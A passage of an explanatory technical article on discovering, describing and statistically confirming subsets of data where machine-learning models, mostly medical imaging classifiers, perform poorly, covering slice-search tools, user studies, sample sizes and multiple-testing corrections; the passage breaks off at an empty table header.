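A negative correlation gives the direction of a trend across models, not its size. Suppose model A is right on 80% of home images and model B on 90%. On the 55,000 selected images, A is right on 75% and B on 73%. On the other 16,433 new images, A is right on 50% and B on 80%. B is better overall in the new setting, by 75% to 69%, and only two points worse on the selected images. Many pairs like this would produce a strong negative correlation, though neither model is near chance on the selected images.

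For this reason, some descriptions of the result go too far. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data" (Jarvis (2026), *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). That could happen, but a correlation of −0.60 allows many exceptions, so the best model need not be one of the worst on the subset. A subset of 55,000 images can also contain a smaller group on which the reversal is strong and many others on which all the models do about equally well.

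OODSelect does not test whether a particular model is better than chance, so the analyst has to compute that model's balanced accuracy and AUROC on the selected cases. On the subset of wildlife photographs, some models were near or below chance. On slides of lymph node tissue, every model stayed above chance, even though the correlation was strongly negative for some subsets there too.

The method also requires a lot of computation and labelled data. Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and needed correct labels for all the new data. They have published their subsets, so developers working with the same public collections can use them directly. A hospital with one purchased model and its own scans can't run the search, but it can still use the finding when choosing between products. The product with the highest accuracy in the vendor's tests may be weaker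 for many of the hospital's patients, so the hospital should compare the candidates on each slice of its own labelled cases.

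## Describing a found slice, and how often the searches find real ones

Domino, OODSelect and similar methods return a list of cases from data a hospital already has. Staff can't use the list to decide whether a new scan belongs to the weak slice. For that, they need a membership rule, such as "a cable crosses the left lung", that they can apply to any scan without knowing the diagnosis or the model's answer.

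A list of errors can look convincing even when the rule it suggests is false. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 scans in the triage example show a pacemaker, and the model is right on 90% of them, the same as on the whole set, so it misreads 200. A search that groups similar errors could show the analyst 20 of these misread scans, all with pacemakers. But the rule "shows a pacemaker" covers all 2,000 scans, and the model is no less accurate on those than on the whole set. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that this often happens with automated searches. It presents SemSlicer, a tool meant to collect every case that matches a stated criterion, so that the analyst can check the whole group.

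Searches over recorded attributes do return a rule, but not every condition in it necessarily matters. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) lists slices that SliceLine found in tests of language models. In one test, the error rate was 88% on a slice with two conditions and 95% after the search added a third. According to the paper, finding such a combination isn't separate evidence that each condition explains the errors. SliceLine picked the combination for its high score, so part of the increase could be luck.

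### Looking for what the cases share

An analyst who looks for a rule by examining only the errors will notice whatever is common in the data. For example, finding that 16 of 20 missed fractures came from portable machines means little if 16 of every 20 detected fractures did too. It helps to compare each error with a correctly classified case from a similar patient with the same diagnosis. The analyst should try more than one kind of matching, because pairs from the same scanner can't reveal a fault that depends on the scanner.

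Small samples also produce false leads. Suppose a feature appears in half of all scans, whether or not the model reads them correctly. In a sample of 20 errors and 20 correct cases, the feature has about a 4% chance of appearing in at least six more errors than correct cases. An analyst who considers 50 such features should expect about two to stand out this much by luck.

Another way to describe a slice is to compare how common each recorded attribute is inside and outside it, as Bissoto and colleagues did for their 15 groups of chest X-rays. An attribute can be more common in a weak slice without defining one. For example, a high body mass index was common in one group where the enlarged-heart model missed most positives. But the model's sensitivity was no lower than usual across all morbidly obese patients, so a rule based on body mass index would probably have been false.

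### Descriptions written by machine

Domino describes slices itself, by choosing from a list of thousands of phrases. Its encoder embeds images and text in the same space. Domino averages the embeddings of the slice's images, subtracts the average embedding for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. For a slice of car photographs, the subtraction should remove what cars have in common and leave what is unusual about the slice. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes a trial on a car classifier, where the slices suggested that the model struggled with racing cars and with photographs taken inside a car.

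This method produces a phrase even if the images have nothing in common, and it can't produce one that is missing from the list. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it on ordinary photographs with weak slices whose names they knew. Domino ranked the right name or a synonym first for 35–41% of the slices, depending on the type of fault, and in its top ten for 49–57%.

Newer methods use language models to describe slices. In *VISLIX* (2025), one model explains each false alarm and each miss separately, and another summarises the explanations for the slice. *ProbeLLM* (2026) gives a language model the typical failures in a cluster together with contrasting pairs of cases, much as a person would compare errors with correct cases. These descriptions are fluent even when they are wrong. Konforti and colleagues, who developed CB-SLICE, give an example from a model that classified faces by sex. For a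 slice of women it had classified as men, one automatic method gave the keyword "native", and Domino's naming step gave "man", which only repeats the model's mistake.

A rule can also be a short program. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes filters that recognise invalid output as a language model writes it. One filter rejects any molecule with three or more carbonyl groups (a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom), and it catches 25% of one model's invalid attempts. The rule defines exactly which molecules match. But the 25% is a share of the errors, and the error rate among matching molecules also depends on how many valid molecules match.

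### Planting a weak slice and looking for it

To measure how often a search finds real slices, researchers plant one whose members they know and check whether the search recovers it. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted three types of fault:

- **Rare cases:** They cut one kind of case to between 1% and 10% of its class in the training data.
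- **Shortcuts:** They selected the data so that the correct label was correlated with some other property, as chest drains are with collapsed lungs.
- **Wrong labels:** They gave up to 30% of one kind of case the wrong label.

They then trained a model and kept the test if the model's accuracy was at least ten points lower on the planted slice. But a trained model may have other weak slices, and finding one of those doesn't count as a success. So they also simulated predictions, with extra errors in the planted slice and random errors everywhere else.

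Their main score is precision at ten. A search ranks the members of each slice it returns from most to least typical. The researchers calculate the fraction of each slice's first ten members that belong to the planted slice, and the highest fraction is the score. Suppose the planted slice consists of scans with cables, and a search returns three slices whose first ten scans include seven, two and zero with cables. The score is then 0.7.

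The score doesn't measure how much of the slice a search finds. If 500 scans have cables, a search can score 1.0 by finding ten of them. Scoring only the best match also favors searches that return many slices. If a tenth of all scans had cables, a search that returned 20 random groups would score about 0.3 on average. The benchmark uses the true answer to pick the best match, but an analyst with a real model doesn't have that answer.

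Domino recovered 36% of the 1,235 planted slices, while earlier methods recovered at most 23%. With simulated predictions and the best type of encoder, its average precision at ten was 0.57 on photographs, 0.77 on chest X-rays and 0.70 on brain recordings. It scored 0.64 on photographs with rare cases or wrong labels, about twice as much as the next-best method. But on photographs with shortcuts, it did worse than a baseline that simply sorted the cases into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. This may be because a strong shortcut causes most of the errors, so almost any sample of them contains the planted slice.

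Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give people a false sense of security. With a 36% success rate, a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no weak slice of the planted kind. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has one such slice. If the search finds nothing, and it never raises a false alarm, that probability falls only to 39%.

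### CB-SLICE's scores

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with older searches on four datasets with known weak groups: birds on unusual backgrounds (Waterbirds), blond men and women with heavy makeup (CelebA), cats outdoors and dogs indoors (MetaShift), and certain pairs of handwritten digits (MNIST-Sum). In each cell below, the first number is precision at ten, and the second is the share of the whole matched slice that belongs to the known group.

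| Search | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| Domino | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| *k*-means | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.08 |
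| Spotlight | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

On Waterbirds, seven of Domino's ten most typical images belonged to the known group, but only 17% of the whole slice did. A person writing a description would have found the right rule from those ten images, but probably not from a random sample of the slice.

CB-SLICE's lead is partly due to the set-up. It works on models trained with labelled concepts, and in these tests the concepts included the properties that defined the weak groups, such as the background or blond hair. Domino had to find those properties in the images. CB-SLICE also clusters only errors, so correctly classified cases can't dilute its slices. This makes a large difference on Waterbirds, where the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. The results are good evidence that concept labels help when they cover the fault, but much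 weaker evidence about faults that nobody has thought to label.

All four datasets are also simpler than most real problems. *GH-ESD* (2025), which covers systems that locate objects within an image, points out that existing benchmarks mostly use whole-image classification and simplified shortcuts, as Waterbirds and CelebA do.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Even if a search returns the right cases, a person may describe them wrongly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students who had some training in machine learning. The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and the researchers planted no faults in it. They used photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Every photograph in a slice contained the same kind of object, so every error was a failure to detect that object.

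The slices came from Domino, from PlaneSpot (a similar search that clusters the model's embeddings together with its confidence), and from a baseline that picked missed photographs at random. Each method supplied four slices per object, making 60 in total. Each participant saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each slice. For every slice, participants looked at 20 photographs with the errors marked. They described a group on which they thought the model did badly, selected the photographs that fitted their description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

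To check the 180 hypotheses, the researchers then used CLIP to rank other photographs by similarity to each description, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these matches was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of photographs of the same object.

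| Source of the slice | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Overall, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. Only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant. Participants also found slices from both searches easier to describe than random errors.

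Slices that looked coherent were no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. Among the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the correlation between the number of photographs that fitted the description and whether the hypothesis was correct was 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two searches. Johnson and colleagues suggest the same explanation as in the pacemaker example, that the searches look for errors and so can return an unusually bad sample from a group on which the model does well overall.

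Participants often disagreed, too. All three people gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from the two searches, and they gave three different ones for 30%. One slice they agreed on was broccoli on pizza. Asking several people to describe a slice independently is worthwhile because different answers give the analyst more hypotheses to test.

The percentages depend somewhat on how the researchers found matching photographs. CLIP tends to retrieve clear views of an object. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the photographs most similar to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all photographs containing it. The researchers therefore used a comparison sample that CLIP had also retrieved. When they compared with all photographs of the object, fewer hypotheses counted as correct, but their main findings held. The participants were students looking at everyday objects, and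 radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse. The study is still good evidence that people need to check a description before acting on it, because about a quarter of the hypotheses from even the better search were wrong. A hypothesis also needed only a 20-point gap to count as correct, so the model could still be well above chance on the photographs it described.

### Later studies

Most of the later user studies did not test whether people's hypotheses about weak slices were correct. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) asked 100 people how generated images resembled maps of the areas a classifier had focused on. *HiBug2* asked participants which of two searches they preferred.

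Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested how well four methods could describe the topics on which a language model does poorly. They used two sets of questions, such as school mathematics problems sorted by topic, and counted a topic as weak if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. Each method then described the model's failures, and a language model rated the best description of each weak topic from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect).

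The simplest method gave GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asked what they had in common. Its average rating was between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. A method that clustered embeddings first had average ratings between 2.4 and 3.1. According to the researchers, a 4 usually means the method described the topic in enough detail, while a 3 often means it left out something important. The rating doesn't penalise false descriptions, so a method could score well and still give the analyst many wrong leads.

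They also taught 20 people an earlier set of machine-written descriptions of where GPT-3.5 did well and badly. Participants judged whether to rely on the model for the same 20 questions before and after the lesson. Their judgements improved in 18 of the 20 cases. The study had no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the gain.

Results varied widely by subject. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. A vague membership rule can therefore leave people worse at predicting failures than no rule.

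### A search that found an easy slice

A search can also meet its objective and return a slice on which the model is nearly always right. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, ran a blind test on Waterbirds with a model whose accuracy was 76.3% on average and 57.3% on the worst known group. The search could use the correct bird labels and a rough signal for land or water, but Mansouri kept the real background labels hidden until the search had chosen its slice and the model's results on separate test data had been recorded.

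The search picked a slice on which the model was 98.8% accurate. Landbirds on land, the ordinary combination, made up 97% of it.

This happened because the search was looking for low "information", not for errors. Leaving aside some adjustments for stability, its measure was

min_a E[*p*(1 − *p*)(*z* − *ab*)²]

where *p* is the predicted probability, *z* is the model's score on a standard scale, and *b* is the background signal. The measure is low when the background explains most of the score, but also when the model is confident. An image with *p* = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, and one with *p* = 0.99 has a weight of only 0.01. Confident predictions are usually right, so the search tends to pick easy cases. Replacing the land-or-water signal with a random one gave similarly low information and a slice with 94% landbirds on land, which suggests that confidence mattered more than the background.

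Mansouri also ran a search for high loss with the same target size. It selected landbirds in three of five runs and waterbirds in the other two. Landbirds on water made up 58.4% of its selections on average, which implies about 97% in the three landbird runs. This simpler search was clearly better at finding a group with many errors.

An accurate slice can still be worth knowing about if the model relies on a shortcut there. In a separate experiment with another model, Mansouri moved waterbirds from their original water backgrounds to new ones. Accuracy was 93.2% on other water backgrounds and 40.6% on land. But this was a known group, and Mansouri did not test whether the slice from the blind search was unusually sensitive to its background, so the present evidence does not support calling that slice a weakness.

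### What to write down

A good description of a slice contains a membership rule, a count, example cases and a prediction that could turn out to be false. For the scans with cables, it might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Membership rule | A cable outside the body crosses either lung on the image |
| Count | 500 of 10,000 scans, of which 250 are positive; the model is wrong on 250 |
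| Example cases | Ten typical scans, five borderline ones and five that just miss the rule, including some that the model read correctly |
| Prediction | On new scans, balanced accuracy will be below 60% with a cable and above 85% without one, on the same wards and machines |

The rule should mention neither the model's output nor the diagnosis. Two people can test the wording by applying it separately to the same 100 scans. If they often disagree, the rule needs to be more exact. Johnson and colleagues give the example of stop signs "far away from the camera", where people would disagree about what distance counts as far away.

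The count has to cover every case that fits the rule, including those the search did not return. The analyst should write down the prediction before looking at new data, with numbers for cases both inside and outside the slice. If balanced accuracy on new scans with cables were 85%, the description would be wrong, even if every error in the original list showed a cable.

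## Confirming on fresh data that a slice is at chance

A prediction such as "balanced accuracy will be below 60% on scans with cables" needs to be tested on labelled cases that were not used in the search, because the search picked the slice for its poor score, and some poor scores are due to luck.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on every kind of case, and an analyst checks 1,000 separate slices of 25 cases each. The model should get about 20 right in each slice. A score of 13 or fewer would look like guessing, and the probability of that in any given slice is only 0.154%. But the probability that it happens in at least one slice is 1 − (1 − 0.00154)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 79%, even though the model has no weak slices. On 25 new cases from such a slice, the model would get about 20 right.

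Suppose one of the 1,000 slices really is at chance. The model will score 13 or fewer on that slice about two times in three, while the other 999 slices will produce about 1.5 such scores by luck. Most of the suspicious slices will be flukes, and the analyst can't identify which ones from the search scores alone.

### One test on separate data

Before searching, the analyst randomly divides the labelled cases into a search set and a confirmation set. All cases from one patient should go into the same set, because two X-rays of the same chest a day apart are nearly the same case. The analyst can search the search set as widely as they like. They then write down the slice's membership rule, the metric, the margin (the score below which they will call the model no better than chance) and the number of slices they will test. They score the slice on the confirmation set only after writing these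 down, and they do so only once.

However many slices the search went through, the confirmation cases had no influence on the rule, so they are an ordinary sample from the slice and the usual intervals apply. Changing the rule after seeing the result undoes this. If an analyst tries five rules on the same confirmation set at the 5% level, and none of them describes a real fault, the chance of "confirming" at least one is about 23% if the tests are independent. A revised rule needs new cases. (Repeated checks of a deployed model over time raise a similar problem.)

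*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses this division to test whether a model has become much worse for some group after a move to a new setting. Its method, SHIFT, learns a candidate group from one part of the data and tests it on the rest. Beforehand, an expert chooses the smallest group and the smallest drop in performance that matter. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, half of them for testing, SHIFT detected one kind of planted fault in 94% of runs and another in 56%. A fault may therefore be real even if it isn't detected in the confirmation set.

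The search set should usually be smaller than the test set. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, show for a similar test that the chance of detecting a fault depends much more on the amount of test data than on the amount of search data. They advise giving the search just enough cases to find the group. In the test set, only the cases in the group need labels, because a good membership rule doesn't use the diagnosis. If 5% of scans show a cable, finding 150 with a cable means checking about 3,000 scans, but an expert has to diagnose only the 150.

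### "Worse than elsewhere" and "at chance"

To show that a model is at chance on a slice, the analyst needs an upper confidence limit on the slice's score that lies below the margin. A confidence interval that excludes zero for the difference between the slice and the rest of the data shows only that the model is worse on the slice than elsewhere.

Suppose half the scans in a slice are positive and the triage model is right on 29 of 50. Its accuracy is 58%, with a Wilson interval from 44% to 71%. Even the upper limit is far below the model's 90% accuracy on all scans, so the model is clearly worse on this slice. But the interval includes both 50%, which is guessing, and 70%, which might be accurate enough to be useful, so we can't tell from these 50 scans whether the model is at chance.

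Small slices rarely produce significant results, so a score that does not differ significantly from 50% is not enough to call a slice "at chance". A model that is right on 14 of 20 cases is not significantly better than guessing (*p* = 0.058), but the confidence interval for its accuracy extends to 85%. A model that guesses can also score well on a small sample. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites tests on small datasets in which classifiers reached 70% accuracy on two-class problems, although the labels contained no information.

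A larger sample can show both that a model is better than chance and that its accuracy is below a chosen margin, such as 60%. According to *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, a model must exceed 56% on 200 cases to be significantly better than chance at the 5% level. To be significantly below 60%, it must score 54% or less, so no score on 200 cases can show both. A score of 55% on 1,000 cases does show both, and a model with that score has some skill but probably too little to be useful. No sample can prove that accuracy is exactly 50%, so the analyst should report the margin ("accuracy is below 60%") and explain why a model below it would be useless.

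*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) makes a similar distinction for gaps between groups. The auditor sets the largest tolerable gap in advance and computes a lower confidence limit for the actual gap. If the limit is above the tolerance, the auditor can certify a violation. If it is between zero and the tolerance, the gap is real, but the auditor hasn't shown that it is too large. For early screening, where missing a fault is worse than raising an extra warning, the paper uses a more sensitive test that produces more false alarms. A slice search is more like screening, and the confirmation test more like certification.

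Most slice searches look only for slices that are worse than average. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), for example, defines its target as a slice whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a chosen amount. With language models, such a slice is easy to mistake for one at chance. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems on combinations and arrangements in a mathematics benchmark, but only 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry. The model is weaker on the second topic but still far above chance. The problems ask for an answer, not a choice between two options, so guessing would score close to zero.

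### How many cases a confirmation needs

If the margin is *a*₀ and the true accuracy is *a*₁, the number of cases needed is approximately

*n* = [(*z*_α √(*a*₀(1 − *a*₀)) + *z*_β √(*a*₁(1 − *a*₁))) / (*a*₀ − *a*₁)]²

For a one-sided test at the 5% level, *z*_α is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning the test succeeds four times out of five when the slice is at chance, *z*_β is 0.84. With a margin of 60% and a true accuracy of 50%, this gives ((1.645 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.5)/0.1)², or about 150 cases.

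| Margin | Cases needed if the true accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | 610 |
| 60% | 150 |
| 65% | 65 |
| 70% | 35 |

If the model is right on 74 of 150 scans with cables, the one-sided upper limit on its accuracy is 56%, and the analyst has confirmed the prediction that it is below 60%. If the true accuracy is 55% instead of 50%, the analyst needs about 600 cases to show that it is below 60%.

These figures assume that half the cases are positive. If only 10% are, the analyst should use balanced accuracy and will need about 420 cases when sensitivity and specificity are both near 50%. Only 42 of those cases will be positive, and the sensitivity estimate uses only those.

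Several cases from one patient also give less information than the same number from different patients. If each patient contributes *m* cases and results from the same patient have correlation *ρ*, the effective number of cases is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With three X-rays from each of 50 patients and a correlation of 0.5, the 150 X-rays give about as much information as 75 independent ones.

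The choice of confidence interval matters in small slices. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 questions. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, was too narrow. At 100 questions, it contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, and with fewer questions it did so less often. If a model gets every question right, this interval has zero width. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, while Wilson intervals came close to their stated coverage. When questions came in groups, such as several about one passage, the standard adjustment for grouping still gave the wrong coverage in small samples.

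The number of cases falls quickly as a slice narrows. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the example of a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only six Hispanic women over 80. The paper's method uses regression to estimate performance in groups with fewer than 25 cases. This should reduce noise, but such a method relies on patterns shared across groups, so it could hide a failure that appears in only one combination of attributes. It seems better suited to choosing which slices need more labels than to confirming that a slice is at chance.

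### Testing several slices

An analyst who tests several slices on the confirmation set has to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. Suppose the search produced ten slices, each with 150 evenly split confirmation cases, and the margin is 60%. The *p* value is the probability that the model would score this low or lower on a slice if its true accuracy there were exactly 60%. The table shows the six slices with the lowest scores.

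| Slice | Correct out of 150 | *p* value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 73 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 75 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 76 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 77 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 82 | 0.11 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.005 and confirms two slices. It keeps the chance of any false confirmation to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of confirmations that are false. The analyst sorts the *p* values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th with *i* × 0.05/10. They then find the largest *p* value within its limit and confirm that slice and every slice with a smaller *p* value, which gives five in this case.

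Bonferroni makes sense when each confirmation has serious consequences, such as withdrawing the model from a group of patients. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list that specialists will examine further. With either method, testing fewer slices requires less data. With ten slices, Bonferroni raises the number of cases needed in each from 150 to about 280.

Zeng and colleagues test every topic in their tree of mathematical skills without such a correction, which they acknowledge, though they assess the resulting list of weaknesses on separate questions. Bissoto and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction to their 15 groups of chest X-rays, but they tested whether accuracy on each group differed from accuracy on the remaining images, not whether it was at chance. They found a significant difference for 11 groups. Only five groups had an accuracy below the overall 87%, so the model was probably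 more accurate on at least six of those 11 than on the remaining images.

### Statements about many groups at once

Some methods give valid limits for a whole collection of groups, so the auditor can look at all the results and then pick the worst group. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, do this with the bootstrap. Each time they redraw the test cases, they measure how far every group's score moves from its original value, scale the movements so that small groups don't dominate, and record the largest. The 95th percentile of these maxima is a constant, *t*. Applied to accuracy, the upper limit for a group *G* is then approximately

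observed accuracy in *G* + *t* × *σ* / √P(*G*)

where P(*G*) is the group's share of the data and *σ* is the standard deviation of the right-or-wrong results. In large samples, there is a 95% chance that the limits hold for every group in the collection. If one group's upper limit is below the margin, the auditor can report it without a second dataset, provided that they fixed the collection in advance.

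The same approach can help rule out weak groups. For example, Cherian and Candès tested prediction ranges designed to contain the true value 90% of the time, using 4,000 simulated cases and 1,275 overlapping intervals of an input that ran from 0 to 5. They concluded with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1.

The tradeoff is wide limits for small groups, and the guarantee requires a fairly large sample. In one simulation, limits that should have held 90% of the time held 81–84% with 100 or 200 cases, and 88–91% with 1,600.

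To flag groups for attention, Cherian and Candès use Benjamini–Hochberg instead. They prove that it works in large samples for right-or-wrong results, even if the groups overlap, as long as the auditor compares each group with a known value such as a fixed margin. In the COMPAS reoffending scores, they looked for groups whose false positive rate was at least five percentage points above average, and flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. When there is no limit on the possible groups, they recommend using half the data to choose a short list and the other half to test it, as described above.

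Feng and colleagues ask a simpler question, whether any badly calibrated group exists. A model is calibrated for a group if its average predicted risk matches the share of the group that has the outcome. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) calls calibration for every combination of patient characteristics practically unachievable, so a useful test has to tolerate small errors. Feng and colleagues set a tolerance *δ* in advance. To find risks that are too low, they first use part of the data to train several models that predict the original model's error. They sort the remaining cases by predicted error, largest first, and keep a running total of the actual errors beyond the tolerance. The test statistic is the highest total reached:

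*T* = max Σ (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ − *δ*) × *g*(*x*ᵢ), summed over cases with *g*(*x*ᵢ) ≥ *c*

Here *y*ᵢ is the outcome, *p*ᵢ is the predicted risk, *g*(*x*ᵢ) is the predicted error, and the maximum is over the error models and the cut-off *c*. If a badly calibrated group exists, its cases should come early in the list and raise the total. Feng and colleagues compare *T* with its values in simulated data where every predicted risk is too low by exactly *δ*.

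They tried the test on a model that predicted death within a year for patients of a San Francisco hospital. With a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points and at most 8,000 test cases, it detected underestimated risks in all 40 repetitions. The test does not identify the affected group, but follow-up plots pointed to patients under 60 with a predicted risk above 40%.

A model can be calibrated for a slice as a whole and still be at chance there. For example, if it gives everyone in the slice the slice's average risk, its AUROC there is 0.5. Feng and colleagues' test can detect this if the available variables distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients within the slice. If no variable does, the model can pass the test and still be at chance. Other calibration tests may miss even an obvious case. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) reports that a test based on calibration bands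 did not reject a model that makes the same prediction for every case.

### When only one group has enough data

Often the data are too few to confirm a weak group. Adu Bonsu's comparison of two intensive-care models, a random forest and a logistic regression, shows how quickly this happens. The study ranks its 158 groups by an index that combines the gap between the models' AUROCs with the group's death rate. These are five of the nine groups with a clear gap:

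| Group | Admissions | Index (95% interval) | Enough data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac diagnosis, aged 80 or over | 581 | 0.31 (0.22–0.40) | No |
| Cardiac diagnosis, aged 65–79 | 1,302 | 0.21 (0.16–0.26) | No |
| Cardiac diagnosis, men | 2,168 | 0.20 (0.16–0.24) | No |
| Cardiac diagnosis, all patients | 3,386 | 0.19 (0.16–0.22) | Yes |
| Under 40 with no recorded chronic illness | 4,106 | 0.12 (0.07–0.17) | No |

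The oldest cardiac patients had the highest index, above the priority threshold of 0.25, but its interval extended below the threshold and the group was too small for a reliable result. The group of young patients was the largest in the table but was still too small, probably because few of them died and the precision of an AUROC depends on the number of deaths as well as the number of patients. Of the 156 groups for which Adu Bonsu could calculate a required size, 57 were large enough. They included three quarters of the groups defined by one attribute, 31% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three.

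The ranking did not carry over to other data, as the correlation between the index on the test set and the AUROC gap on the validation set was only 0.03. The index also includes the death rate, which may partly explain the mismatch, but the order of the groups is a poor guide to which is worst. In simulations with 25 patients and two equally good models, the procedure detected a gap 61% of the time. The study measures disagreement between models, so it doesn't show that either one is at chance in any group. But a hospital that wanted to confirm a chance-level slice among its oldest cardiac patients would face the same shortage of data.

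### False explanations that fresh data do not remove

A confirmation set protects against low scores caused by luck, but wrong labels and badly defined slices can produce the same low score in every new sample, so the analyst has to check for them separately.

The labels should be checked first. If a model's true accuracy is *a* and a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, its measured accuracy is *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. With 40% wrong labels, a model that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 58% of the time. Experts can relabel a random sample from the slice without seeing the old label or the model's answer. The sample must include cases the model seemed to get right, because if the experts recheck only the apparent errors, every correction will raise the model's score.

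Experts may also be unable to settle the cases. If two radiologists agree no more often than chance, the image may not contain the answer. The low score may then be weak evidence about the model if the labels came from a single radiologist's opinion, but the model really is at chance if they came from a biopsy or later events. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, describe a fair way to ask experts whether a patient's condition had visibly changed by a given time. Reviewers see only what was on record by then, without the model's output. The researchers mix records of patients with and without later complications, and report how well the reviewers agree. They also warn that some outcomes, such as the time of the first antibiotic, depend on clinicians' actions, so a label may partly reflect when someone became suspicious.

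A different mix of classes can lower accuracy even if the model is equally good everywhere. The share of enlarged hearts in Bissoto and colleagues' groups ranged from 8% to 61%. With 61% enlarged hearts, the model's overall sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of 65%, so most of the fall in accuracy from 87% to the 61% measured in group A5 could come from the class mix. Analysts can make this comparison by reweighting the whole test set to match the slice. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) does so for the mix of outcomes and, separately, for the mix of inputs. If the reweighted score is as low as the slice's actual score, the mix explains the gap.

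Some slices fail because of how the analyst defined them. The formal definition in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* allows the membership rule to use the true label. A rule such as "positive scans the model calls negative" gives zero accuracy in every sample, for any model that makes such mistakes. Selecting whatever the model flags, as the search nearly did in group A5, always gives 50% balanced accuracy.

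If the slice's property comes in degrees, the analyst can also check whether errors become more common as it gets stronger. *GH-ESD* keeps a proposed weakness only if the rank correlation between the two is at least 0.5 and statistically significant. For the scans with cables, errors should become more common as the cable covers more of the lung. If they don't, that would suggest that something else about those scans causes the errors, though there would also be no trend if any visible cable were enough to cause them.

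Even a confirmed drop in accuracy may come from the data feed. Singh and colleagues studied a readmission model that had been moved from an academic hospital to one serving mostly poorer patients. Accuracy was 15.4% lower for a group that made up 41.8% of patients at the new hospital. Their method, SHIFT, pointed to the number of emergency visits, and they found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the drop that SHIFT had attributed to differences in the patients' recorded characteristics was no longer significant.

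## Acting on a confirmed slice and monitoring the deployed model

Sometimes the repair is simple, as it was when two hospitals extracted the same number from their records in different ways. Otherwise, the hospital has to choose between quick measures that limit the harm and slower ones that might remove the fault. The table lists these measures from fastest to slowest.

| Measure | What it needs | Main cost | How it can fail |
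|---|---|---|---|
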